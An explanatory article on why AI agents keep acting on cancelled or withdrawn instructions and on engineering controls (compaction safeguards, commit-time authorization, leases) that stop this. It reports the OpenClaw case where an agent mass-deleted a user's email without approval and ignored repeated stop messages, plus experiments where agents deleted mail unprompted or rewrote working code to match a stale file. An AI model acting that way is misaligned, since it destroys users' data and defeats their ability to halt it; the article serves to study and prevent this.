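# Technical controls that stop AI agents from acting on superseded instructions

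## How agents come to act on replaced instructions

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, editing files or changing database records, and other programs carry them out. An instruction to an agent is superseded when somebody entitled to do so replaces, narrows or withdraws it, as when a customer cancels an order, a manager narrows a task or an administrator withdraws an approval while the agent is working. The agent can keep acting on the superseded instruction, often without any component malfunctioning. Most of the experiments on this problem date from 2026, but the remedies borrow heavily from older work on access control and databases.

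### The agent loop

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model its context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format that software can parse. The request is only a proposed action, because nothing outside has changed yet. The program then dispatches the request to a resource, which is the service or store that applies it, such as a mail server or ticket system. The resource makes the change, called the effect, and returns a result. The program adds that result to the context and the loop starts again.

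The commit point is the last moment between the model's reply and the effect at which a system can still withhold the effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of approvals that lapse while an agent is still preparing to act, calls this moment the "commit boundary". It is easy to change an instruction before the commit point, but afterwards someone has to deal with the effect, for example by apologising for an email or tracking down a parcel.

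For example, an agent might handle orders for a shop. At 10:00 a customer orders a lamp, and the shop's database records the order as "ship". The agent reads the entry and plans to buy a postage label and then ask the warehouse system to dispatch the parcel. At 10:05 the customer cancels, and the entry changes to "cancelled". At 10:10 the agent's dispatch request reaches the warehouse system, which is the resource here, and the warehouse ships the cancelled order.

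The shop's database was correct throughout. It is the authoritative record, the stored statement of what people currently instruct or permit. It is kept outside the model, and only authorized parties can change it. Many such records have a version number that increases with each change. The order was at version 1 when the agent read it and at version 2 after the cancellation. A program that compared the two numbers at 10:10 would have detected that the plan was based on an outdated version of the order, but the basic loop doesn't include that comparison.

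### Four ways the parcel still goes out

The lamp can reach the post by several routes, and a repair for one may leave the others open.

The cancellation can drop out of the agent's context. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the surrounding program usually replaces older messages with a summary, which is called context compaction. Suppose the cancellation arrived at 10:05 among hundreds of other messages and the program compacted them at 10:07. If the summary contains only "continue dispatching today's orders", the model has only the old instruction to follow.

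*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that compactors tend to keep what an agent needs to continue the task: the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. They are less likely to keep conditions on how to do the work. When the researchers planted such conditions in long conversations, the compactors they tested kept 17% of them on average. Results varied widely, even for a single model: GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in recorded sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can reread a file from disk, but an instruction given in the chat may exist nowhere else. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion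 from another problem with long contexts, in which the rule is still present but the model gives it too little weight.

An agent can also act on a stored plan after the instruction behind it has been replaced. The plan may be carried out by another agent, or by the same one a day later. Suppose a planning agent saved "dispatch the lamp" at 10:01 and a shipping agent executes it at 10:10. The shipping agent may even have version 2 of the order, which shows it as cancelled, in its context, while the plan is based on version 1. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) addresses this mismatch. Fetching the latest data doesn't help, because the agent already has it; only a new plan does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep stored information between sessions, describes closely related problems, including a procedure that an agent learned from one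 success and replays where it no longer fits.

Sometimes an agent has complete context and a sound plan, but someone withdraws a permission after the agent has read it. The shop's agent confirmed at 10:04 that the order was live, spent six minutes on the label and did not check the order again. Ding and colleagues mention a slower version of the same problem, in which a cached credential still grants access long after the user meant it to expire.

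Finally, old work can keep running after a stop. Suppose an agent queues a dispatch request at 10:03 and stops when staff halt it at 10:06. A background process can still send the request to the warehouse at 10:10. The same problem occurs on the servers that run the model. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes changes to vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, that attach a version number (the paper's term is "epoch") to each request. If the epoch advances while a computation is partway through a step, the server does not publish the result.

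### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

The best-known case comes from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had given OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can, as Krebs on Security (2026) explains, manage an inbox and execute programs without waiting for a prompt. Yue's posts, reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), show that she originally asked the agent to check the inbox "and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

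The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Her screenshot of the chat shows its commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed all the processes there. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to the agent's own later message in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

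Yue blamed compaction. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered a summary, and the summary lost her instruction. Only her word supports this, since the screenshots show the commands and the stop messages but not the summary. PC Gamer allowed for the possibility that none of it was real. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* she concedes that she may have missed something, which leaves open another possible cause.

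The agent's own later statement fits Yue's account badly, but it is poor evidence either way. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered that she had told it to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If the rule had been in the context all along, compaction was not the cause. But Yue's question restated the rule, and a model can easily affirm what a question has just supplied. The agent may also have had access to the original message outside its context. OpenClaw's current documentation page, *Compaction*, says that the full conversation stays on disk and that compaction changes only what the model receives on the next turn. The page also describes a later safeguard, in which the software carries a copy of the user's active request from summary to summary, but still warns that older details and pending requests may leave the context.

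Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. They gave an agent running the model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user told it to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed, which authorised no deletion. The agent then deleted email in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 in which the summary had lost the instruction to wait, and 2 of the 25 in which the instruction was intact. The sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the follow-up message, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. The experiment shows that the mechanism Yue described can produce what she reported, but not whether it did so on her machine.

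The agent broke the rule against acting without approval while that rule was still in force. Yue's messages between 6:01 and 6:03 were new instructions to stop, and they failed for a separate reason. Other users pointed out that OpenClaw aborts a run when it receives the bare word "stop", which, as PC Gamer noted, Yue never sent by itself. The trigger appears to have been narrow. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt a run. An issue of the Openclaw Newsletter dated 25 February, two days after Yue's post, already listed the change. Before that change, the software presumably passed her messages to the model as ordinary conversation, and researchers have had to measure how often models obey stop messages in that form. An operating-system command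 that did not depend on the model ended the run.

### The gap between check and use

Security engineers use the term "time of check to time of use" for the interval in which a withdrawn permission goes unnoticed. A program verifies a condition and relies on it later, but the condition changes in between. In the lamp example, the agent last checked the order at 10:04, the cancellation came at 10:05, and the dispatch followed at 10:10. A second check at 10:09 would have caught this cancellation but missed one that arrived thirty seconds after that check. To close the gap entirely, a system needs an atomic check, which happens in the same indivisible step as the action.

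Conventional programs often cross the gap between checking data and using it in a fraction of a second. An agent may take minutes to plan, or hours if it hands part of the job to another agent or waits for a person. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presented the first study of the weakness this gap creates in agents built on language models. Its benchmark has 66 user tasks in which a file or a service's response might change after the agent checks it but before the agent uses it. Combining three countermeasures (rewriting the prompt, monitoring for changes, and fusing the check and the use into one tool) cut the rate of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

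A check can also fail because it reads the wrong record. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a software deployment, after which the owner revokes the only approval for it. The software, destination and specification stay the same, so a check that compares the resource's version number passes, and the service deploys the software and reports success. In the shop, a manager might withdraw approval for a discounted shipment while the order stays at version 1.

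Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories describing related faults, all since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script the user had approved. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent executed, even though nothing had changed. The advisories are therefore better evidence that products tie approvals loosely to actions than that approvals go stale. But Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two widely used toolkits for building agents, execute an approved call without rereading the approval.

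### What older security work requires

Two texts from the 1970s set out most of the requirements for a check of this kind. The first, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), is a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The danger was that a user could write programs to get at other people's data. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. An implementation must be tamper-proof, handle every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

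Anderson applied these conditions to the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so some references were not checked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to test fully. Both problems also apply to agents. A gate, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action, is of limited use if it covers the shop's dispatch tool but not a command line that the agent can use to reach the warehouse directly. And a language model is a much worse candidate for the monitor than GCOS was, since nobody can analyse one completely.

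In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave Anderson's second condition the name still used today, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder also warned designers to be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because whenever authority changes, the system must update every remembered result. The warning applies almost unchanged to agents. An agent's context is full of remembered results, such as the order as the agent read it and the approval as the manager gave it, and the basic loop has no mechanism for correcting them.

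Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that revoking access is awkward even when the software works. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, since the owner may have just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. They left the choice open, and designers of agents face the same choice whenever an instruction changes halfway through a job.

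### No attacker needed

Much of the security literature on agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or the title of a bug report, to trick it into setting aside its safeguards. Defences try to tell trustworthy text from planted text. They would not help in the lamp example, because the customer really did place the order, the agent was right to read it, and its context contains no hostile text. The instruction stopped being valid at 10:05. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent that starts afresh with each task is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. Once stored information can authorise later actions, filtering the prompt no longer fixes the problem.

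Attackers can still exploit the same openings. *Governance Decay* describes an attack that skews compaction so that the summary omits a legitimate rule, without planting any instruction for the agent to obey. Santos-Grueiro's threat model includes both an adversary who delays a job until its approval has lapsed and users and programs that make harmless changes at an inconvenient moment. The two cases look alike at the commit point, so a control that refuses one should also refuse the other.

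Engineers have taken four approaches to the problem. The first keeps the agent informed by carrying current instructions through compaction and by sending it a notice, a message that an instruction or permission has changed. The second checks authority when an action takes effect, so that the resource, or a gate in front of it, rejects any action the authoritative record no longer permits. The third keeps a derivation record, a list of the exact instruction versions behind each plan, so that software can find the plans an agent must remake when an instruction changes. The fourth cuts off work that belongs to an old instruction by labeling each piece of work with a version number and rejecting results that arrive under an outdated one.

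## The case for keeping the agent informed

Suppose the customer who ordered the lamp writes to the shop instead of pressing the cancel button: "Hold off on the lamp, my sister may have bought me one." The order stays at version 1, so a program that compares version numbers detects no change. A shop employee who read the message would set the parcel aside, and would probably also hold back the matching bulbs and the automatic delivery email, although the customer mentioned neither. A capable language model can draw the same conclusions, which is the best argument for relying on an agent that knows the current instruction.

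OpenAI (2025) asks for this kind of reading in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the spec, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level of authority if it contradicts or overrides the earlier message, or changes the context so that the earlier message is irrelevant. The model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and if the user may have made a mistake, it should ask before doing anything that could have serious consequences. Engineers would struggle to turn these judgements into rules that ordinary software can apply.

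Plain instructions also cover actions that the author of a list of blocked commands didn't think to include. Summer Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" applied to both deleting and archiving, and would have applied to any tool that OpenClaw gained later.

An informed agent can also work with services that don't check whether its instructions are current. Most mail servers and websites carry out any valid request from a logged-in user and hold no record of what that user told an agent. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks on a shop, a forum and other websites and sent them changes in plain language partway through. When the change corrected a mistaken request, the best of the six models completed more than half the tasks. Without the correction, most of the models completed almost none. Santos-Grueiro also tested models on services without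 checks, and the three strongest each made at most one unauthorized change when they were notified in time.

A gate can refuse a dispatch, but an agent has to work out what to do instead. In Santos-Grueiro's coding trials, the same three models learned mid-task that they had lost approval to release software to the live system. They released it to a separately approved staging system, as their instructions directed.

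All this assumes that the change reaches the model and that the model gives it priority over the instructions it replaces. Developers have methods for both, and two studies from 2026 show what happens when either is missing.

### Ways of delivering a change

The simplest method is for the program that runs the agent loop to add a notice to the context before the model's next turn. In the usual design, users regain control only when the agent finishes or fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead proposes an open channel through which the agent continuously reports its progress and the user can send a revision at any time without halting the agent.

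A notice cannot affect a reply the model has already written. If the model requests the postage label and the dispatch in the same reply, a cancellation notice that arrives between the two actions is too late to stop the dispatch. In Santos-Grueiro's study, most of the unauthorized changes that the smallest model made despite notices happened this way. The sender of a notice also has to know which agents are relying on the order.

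A status tool lets the agent look up the current state of an order or approval, but the model has to decide to look, and at the right moment. Only one of the five models Santos-Grueiro tested did so in nearly every run after a change.

Other systems give the model a current list of requirements at every turn. In one experiment in *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning under constraints, a separate module listed every constraint the agent had learned and placed the list at the start of the model's input. It kept only the newest copy so that old lists did not accumulate in the context. This approach suits requirements that are only added, but it needs a further step to handle requirements that somebody withdraws.

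Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built that step into a system called StateForge. They point out that a summary of a conversation can preserve both an old value and its replacement, so the model has to work out which applies. Before the agent starts work, StateForge uses a second model to remove superseded requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. For example, if a customer switched from express to standard delivery, the second model should also remove the deadline for catching the express van. The method recovered part of the performance that agents lost when users changed their minds.

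Long lists take up context, and the model may give them less attention. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that sends short reminders when they become relevant, such as a reminder of unfinished items when the agent is about to declare a task complete. These reminders only repeat existing instructions. If someone changed an instruction but forgot to update the matching reminder, the agent would receive the superseded version again just as it was about to act.

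Instructions can also be kept in a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, rereads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk after each compaction. Anthropic advises users to add to this file any instruction they have given only in conversation. It also warns that compaction drops rules attached to particular folders or file types, which return only when the agent next works with a matching file.

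Repeating a rule after compaction helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in their inbox experiment, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13.

*Governance Decay* proposes a stricter method called constraint pinning. The software copies rules into a store that compaction cannot alter, inserts them word for word after every summary and checks that the new context still implies them. Agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the actions they were allowed to take. Pinning would also preserve a rule that had been withdrawn, so the software needs to receive trustworthy notice of the withdrawal. This relates to the paper's central open problem, which is how to give operators a channel outside the model's text, where nothing in the context can forge their authority.

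### A correction one request away

Agents that work over weeks keep short notes from earlier sessions, sometimes with a link to the record behind each note. They can't recheck every note before every decision. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes agents check when they can check only a few.

Each agent inherited six one-line memories about a business whose figures were declining. One memory prohibited reusing a targeted discount that had hurt customer retention. The prohibition came from a record dated day 31. A newer record withdrew it on day 68, but the memory was not updated. On day 76 the agent could request the source records for two of the six memories. If it requested them for the discount memory, it received the old record with the new one beneath it, so that one request was enough to reveal the change. On day 79 a competitor cut its prices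 again, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to choose among five actions.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI followed the withdrawn prohibition in 116 of 150 runs, or 77%. Nakayashiki found a rate of 75% both when he reworded the test and when he changed the business problem to choosing a supplier.

The models almost always followed the correction once they saw it. In the first test, agents requested the discount memory's source in 32 of the 150 runs and followed the newer record in all 32, compared with only 2 of the other 118. Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two requests with a request for the discount memory, and the number of decisions in line with the newer record rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Ten other models, mostly from other companies, showed the same pattern.

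The agents seem to have skipped the memory partly because it sounded settled. They requested its source in about a fifth of runs, but in about two thirds when Nakayashiki replaced the bad outcome and the prohibition with neutral text. The experiment doesn't establish why. Allowing more requests largely removed the problem. With four requests for six memories, agents checked the critical one 89% of the time.

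Nakayashiki also tried to direct the agents' attention. Showing the date of the latest source record beside every memory made no measurable difference. Three of the six memories had newer records, and a date does not indicate which change matters to the decision. Adding a one-sentence rule to prefer memories that state a limit on an action under consideration worked much better, raising decisions in line with the newer record from 16 of 150 to all 150. But only three memories in that test stated a limit, and the outdated one concerned the most tempting action, so the rule almost gave agents the answer. A store with hundreds of prohibitions would be a much harder test.

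The scenarios were scripted, so they don't show how often stored instructions go out of date in practice. The superseded instruction was always a prohibition, so the agents erred by not doing something that had become permissible. Nakayashiki did not test the withdrawal of a permission, where an agent that missed the change could do something its owner had forbidden.

### A conflict noticed and a stale file obeyed

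An agent that receives a change still has to weigh it against everything else in its context. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, and finally tool output. This protects against prompt injection, since planted text usually arrives as tool output.

Legitimate corrections also often arrive as tool output. Suppose a user asks the shop's agent to dispatch today's orders, and the agent looks up the lamp order and finds it marked "cancelled". The request came from a user, but the cancellation came from a tool. The Model Spec allows a higher-ranking instruction to delegate authority to tool output, so a developer could tell the agent in advance that an order's current status overrides any plan to ship it.

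Experiments with coding agents suggest what happens without such a rule. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects in which a written standard contradicted the working code. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it called for worse code. In a separate comparison, agents that had only the code to go on chose the better form in 33% of decisions, while agents with an outdated standard never did.

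In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (October 2026) looked for the reason and a remedy. Instruction files easily become outdated. They cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first committing them. For 24 days, even the repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, had a file instructing agents to update a document that no longer existed.

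Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file called for another, for example printing status messages instead of logging them. They asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature that required four or five choices between the conventions. Each convention was in the code in some projects and in the instruction file in others, so a model's own preference could not explain the results.

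Each agent did every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, Xu and Wu added an instruction to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
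|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

For the two agents together, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. In the runs reported in the first column, Claude Code pointed out the conflict unprompted in 79 of 80, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the stale file. One of its replies treated the working code as the error, listing existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex CLI rewrote the code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

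Xu and Wu attribute this to the ranking of sources. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. The added sentence is also an instruction, and it tells the model which of the two to follow. Claude Code introduces its instruction files with an emphatic demand for obedience, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Codex CLI adds no such demand and followed the stale file even more often.

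Nakayashiki's agents usually went wrong because the correction never reached them, whereas Claude Code had the relevant evidence in its context but gave it too little weight. A developer who relies on keeping the agent informed has to solve both problems, and solving one does little to solve the other.

The one-sentence remedy also depends on knowing in advance which source is likely to be out of date. In every project Xu and Wu built, the file was out of date. But a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" could equally record a decision the team made yesterday and has not yet carried out, and the remedy would then lead the agent to ignore the newest instruction. Users also cannot count on one instruction file to outrank another, since Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may follow either when a personal rule and a project rule conflict.

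Xu and Wu distinguish between rules for the agent and descriptions of the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the agent should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which the agent can compare with the code. Developers often phrase descriptions as commands, and the wording stays the same after the code changes. Xu and Wu suggest that companies train models to check descriptions against the code before relying on them.

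Checking the code would help an agent catch an outdated description of it, because the code can serve as the authoritative record. An instruction such as "wait for my approval" has no counterpart in the project's files, so an agent cannot learn by inspecting them that the user has changed it. The agent needs the user's new message or a separate record of the change.

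## The case for checking authority when an action takes effect

In the lamp example, the warehouse system could check the order's status itself before shipping. At 10:10 it would find the order cancelled and would not ship the lamp, regardless of what the agent had read, forgotten or concluded.

A check at this point also catches changes that come too late for a notice. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. The agent needed a permission for each account, and the account's owner revoked it immediately before the agent's first write to the shop's database. Without a check, four of the five models made the revoked change in all three tasks. The fifth, which seldom finished a task, made it once. All these runs received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state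 of the database. When the system checked the permission in the same step as the write, no revoked change went through. This result follows from the design and would hold for any model.

### Comparing version numbers

The simplest check compares version numbers. The agent's program saves the version number of each record the agent relied on. When the agent submits an action, a gate reads the version numbers again and blocks the action if any of them has changed.

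Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, describe a more permissive gate built on this comparison. They mainly want to avoid repeating expensive model calls whenever an input changes, so a new version number doesn't always block an action. The action can proceed if the software has already recomputed the affected result and found it equivalent, or if the new value lies within a range the software has tested and found to leave the result unchanged. In one example, an assistant decides that a piece of equipment is cheap enough to buy directly, and the price then rises from 42,000 to 43,500. The decision stands because the tested range runs up to 50,000. At 53,000 the assistant would have to decide again, and a new version of the purchasing rules would suspend the range.

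Li and colleagues repeat the authorization check at submission for payments, account permissions and other high-risk actions, even if the tested range covers the change. They ran the gate on 1,200 purchase proposals. It blocked 47 in which the software had reused an earlier decision even though a related permission had since changed, and it approved the rest. The researchers chose the mix of proposals, so the share blocked doesn't indicate how often permissions change in practice.

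The gate caught those 47 because the facts it compared included permissions. Many services compare only the version of the record they are about to change. HTTP has a standard header for this, If-Match. The client names the version it read, and the server refuses the request if the record has changed since. Santos-Grueiro tested If-Match on a ticket system with a separate approval service. An agent prepared a change to a ticket at version 7, and the approval then became invalid while the ticket stayed at version 7. Because the versions matched, the ticket system applied the unauthorized change in all 15 runs.

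Comparing the approval's version as well would catch this case, but it would also block an action that a second approval still covers. The gap between check and use remains unless the comparison happens in the same step as the effect.

### What a justification must contain

Santos-Grueiro proposes a condition called commit-time authorization, which deals with both problems. An effect is authorized only if at least one complete justification for it is valid at the moment it happens. A justification is a set of signed claims, such as "approval 3 permits closing this ticket" and "the ticket is at version 7". Each claim comes from the service responsible for the fact in it, and a policy lists the claims a justification must include for each kind of action.

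Let σ stand for the current state of the world, c for the exact action, Π for the policy and 𝒞 for the set of justifications on offer. The action is authorized if

∃ J ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid_Π((σ, c), J)

or, in words, if some justification J in the set is valid for this action in this state under this policy. Validity has seven parts. The examples in the table assume that a manager at the shop has approved shipping the lamp at a discount.

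| Part | What must be true when the effect happens | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The permission has not expired, and nobody has revoked or replaced it | The manager withdraws the discount |
| Current premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The customer changes the order from one lamp to six |
| Completed dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The payment has not cleared |
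| Match with the exact action | The permission covers this action, with this target and these details | The agent requests delivery to another address |
| Eligible path | The run that produced the request is still active | Staff have cancelled the run |
| Trusted issuers | Each claim comes from a service entitled to make it | The "approval" comes from a web page |
| One justification | All the claims belong together | The gate combines parts of two different approvals |

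Every policy must require a grant and a match with the exact action, and whoever writes the policy decides which other parts it needs. For example, Santos-Grueiro's policy for publishing code also requires a premise about the state of the code repository, while one for a simple database does not.

Widely used products have failed on several of these parts, according to advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined. In one case, OpenClaw ran a queued action whose grant was no longer live, because its owner had tightened the policy that allowed it. In another, OpenClaw relied on an outdated premise. The list of folders in which the computer looks for programs had changed, so OpenClaw ran a different program under an approved command's name. In Claude Code, the installed plugin did not match the approved one. A user approved the plugin at one fixed commit (a saved version of the code), but the software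 installed the newest commit on a branch with the same name.

A mismatch can be hard to see from the result. In a browser test, a page changed after the agent chose an account but before it clicked. The click altered a different account, and the page displayed "Change saved".

A permission has to identify the whole action. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the signed grants named only an epoch, and three services accepted grants that belonged to other actions. After a 30-line change put the full action into each signed grant, the services rejected all six mismatched grants.

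### Approval 3 and approval 4

The least obvious requirement is that all the claims belong together. Santos-Grueiro explains it with two approvals for the same change to a ticket. Suppose the change is to close the ticket. Version 7 of the ticket describes a fault that engineers have fixed, and a manager gives approval 3 to close it. The customer then writes that the fault has returned, which creates version 8. A second manager reads the message and gives approval 4 to close the ticket anyway. That manager later withdraws approval 4, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

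| | Is the approval live? | Is the ticket still at the version the manager approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, the manager approved version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, the manager approved version 8 |

Neither approval permits closing the ticket now. But suppose a gate checks separately for a live approval and for a premise that matches the current ticket. Approval 3 provides the live grant, and approval 4 provides the current premise. The grant and the premise are both genuine and up to date, so the gate closes the ticket, although no manager who has seen the customer's latest message still agrees to closing it.

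To prevent this, each issuer includes in its signed claim an identifier for the justification the claim belongs to. The gate compares the identifiers and rejects the combination because one claim comes from approval 3 and the other from approval 4. When Santos-Grueiro removed this comparison from a version of the gate built for LangChain, the gate accepted a mixed justification.

If the second manager reinstated approval 4, the gate would still reject the mixed set, but approval 4's own claims would form a complete justification and the ticket could close.

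The safeguard relies on careful issuers, because the gate can't detect the mixture if they reuse an identifier or attach a version-8 premise to approval 3. It is also unclear how much the problem matters in practice, because Santos-Grueiro constructed every case of mixing and found none in the published advisories.

### From proposal to effect

A program called CommitGate (CommitGuard in an earlier version of the paper) applies the condition. The agent proposes an action and passes along identifiers for the justifications it might rely on. Trusted software called an adapter obtains the claims from the services that own the facts, so the agent does not write them. CommitGate then works through the following steps.

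1. If there are no justifications at all, it notes that evidence is missing.
2. Otherwise it takes the justifications in order. If one lacks a claim that the policy requires, it notes the gap and moves on to the next.
3. For a complete justification, it verifies who issued each claim, looks up the current state of each fact and compares the permission with the exact action.
4. As soon as a justification passes, it sends the action to the resource, together with the full list of justifications.
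5. If none passes, it refuses the action. It reports missing evidence if it noted a gap along the way. Otherwise it reports that the evidence was complete but no longer valid, or did not fit the action.

A justification that passes in step 3 can become invalid a moment later. The resource therefore rechecks the justifications in the same indivisible step as the change.

Databases and similar systems already have tools for checking authority when an action takes effect. A lock makes other changes wait until the current one is finished. A compare-and-swap operation writes a new value only if the current value is still the expected one. Santos-Grueiro's version for the database SQLite checks the justification in the same transaction that writes the change. The version for Git, which stores successive versions of code, uses a single transaction to check the approval and the branch's old position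 before moving the branch. A withdrawal blocks the change if it arrives before the transaction. If it arrives during a locked transaction, it has to wait until the transaction finishes, which is too late to stop the change.

The resource repeats the whole selection because the justification that passed in step 3 may not be the only valid one. Suppose two managers have approved the current version of a ticket, recorded as approvals 3 and 4. CommitGate selects approval 3, and then the first manager revokes it. A resource that rechecked only approval 3 would refuse the change. By going through the list again, the resource finds approval 4 and applies the change.

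An agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval. In one LangChain test, all five models put two changes to a ticket into a single message, and an approver approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8. LangChain alone then applied the second change in all five runs, although the approval was for version 7. CommitGate blocked the second change in all five runs, and three of the models then got a new approval and completed it. The approver may well have meant to allow both changes, in which case blocking the second only caused extra work.

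In a larger LangChain test, the five models attempted 131 writes. The gate and the ticket service applied all 62 that had a current approval for the exact change and refused the other 69. The software enforced its policy accurately in this test, but the results don't show whether the policy was a good one, because Santos-Grueiro used the same policy to decide which writes counted as authorized.

### When another service holds the permission

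An atomic check is straightforward if one database holds both the ticket and its approvals. If a separate service holds the approvals, the ticket system can lock its own records while it writes, but it can't lock the approval service's records. It could check whether an approval is live, but the result may be out of date by the time it writes the change.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the justification that CommitGate selected and issues a signed token. The token names the approval, the policy version, the exact action, the ticket version and an expiry time, and includes a unique number called a nonce. The ticket system accepts the token only if it has not expired and the action and version match. It records the nonce as used in the same step as the change, so nobody can use the token twice.

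Reservations descend from leases, which Gray and Cheriton proposed in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease guarantees for a limited time that the server will not let anyone change a file without the leaseholder's approval. In their example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program with a 10-second lease. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation can use its own copy without contacting the server. If somebody tries to install a new version before the lease expires, the server delays the change until every leaseholder has approved it or the leases have expired. A crashed workstation can therefore delay the change by only a few seconds. To reopen a file without contacting the server, a workstation also needs a lease on the file's permission information.

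A reservation has the same kind of time limit as a lease. Gray and Cheriton's server delays the change, so a copy under a valid lease is never out of date. In Santos-Grueiro's system, by contrast, the owner can revoke an approval at once, but a reservation already issued remains usable until it expires. In a test with simulated time, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The resource would still accept the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. An approval service could follow Gray and Cheriton's rule and delay the revocation until tick 13. Its records would then always agree with the resource's, but the unwanted action would still go through.

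Differences between clocks lengthen this window. Suppose a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, it sets the expiry time ε seconds too late. If the ticket system's clock is slow by ε, it accepts the reservation for another ε seconds. The action can therefore take effect up to τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. If reservations last 10 seconds and clocks are accurate to a tenth of a second, a manager who revokes an approval immediately after the service issues a reservation may have to wait 10.2 seconds to be sure the action can no longer happen.

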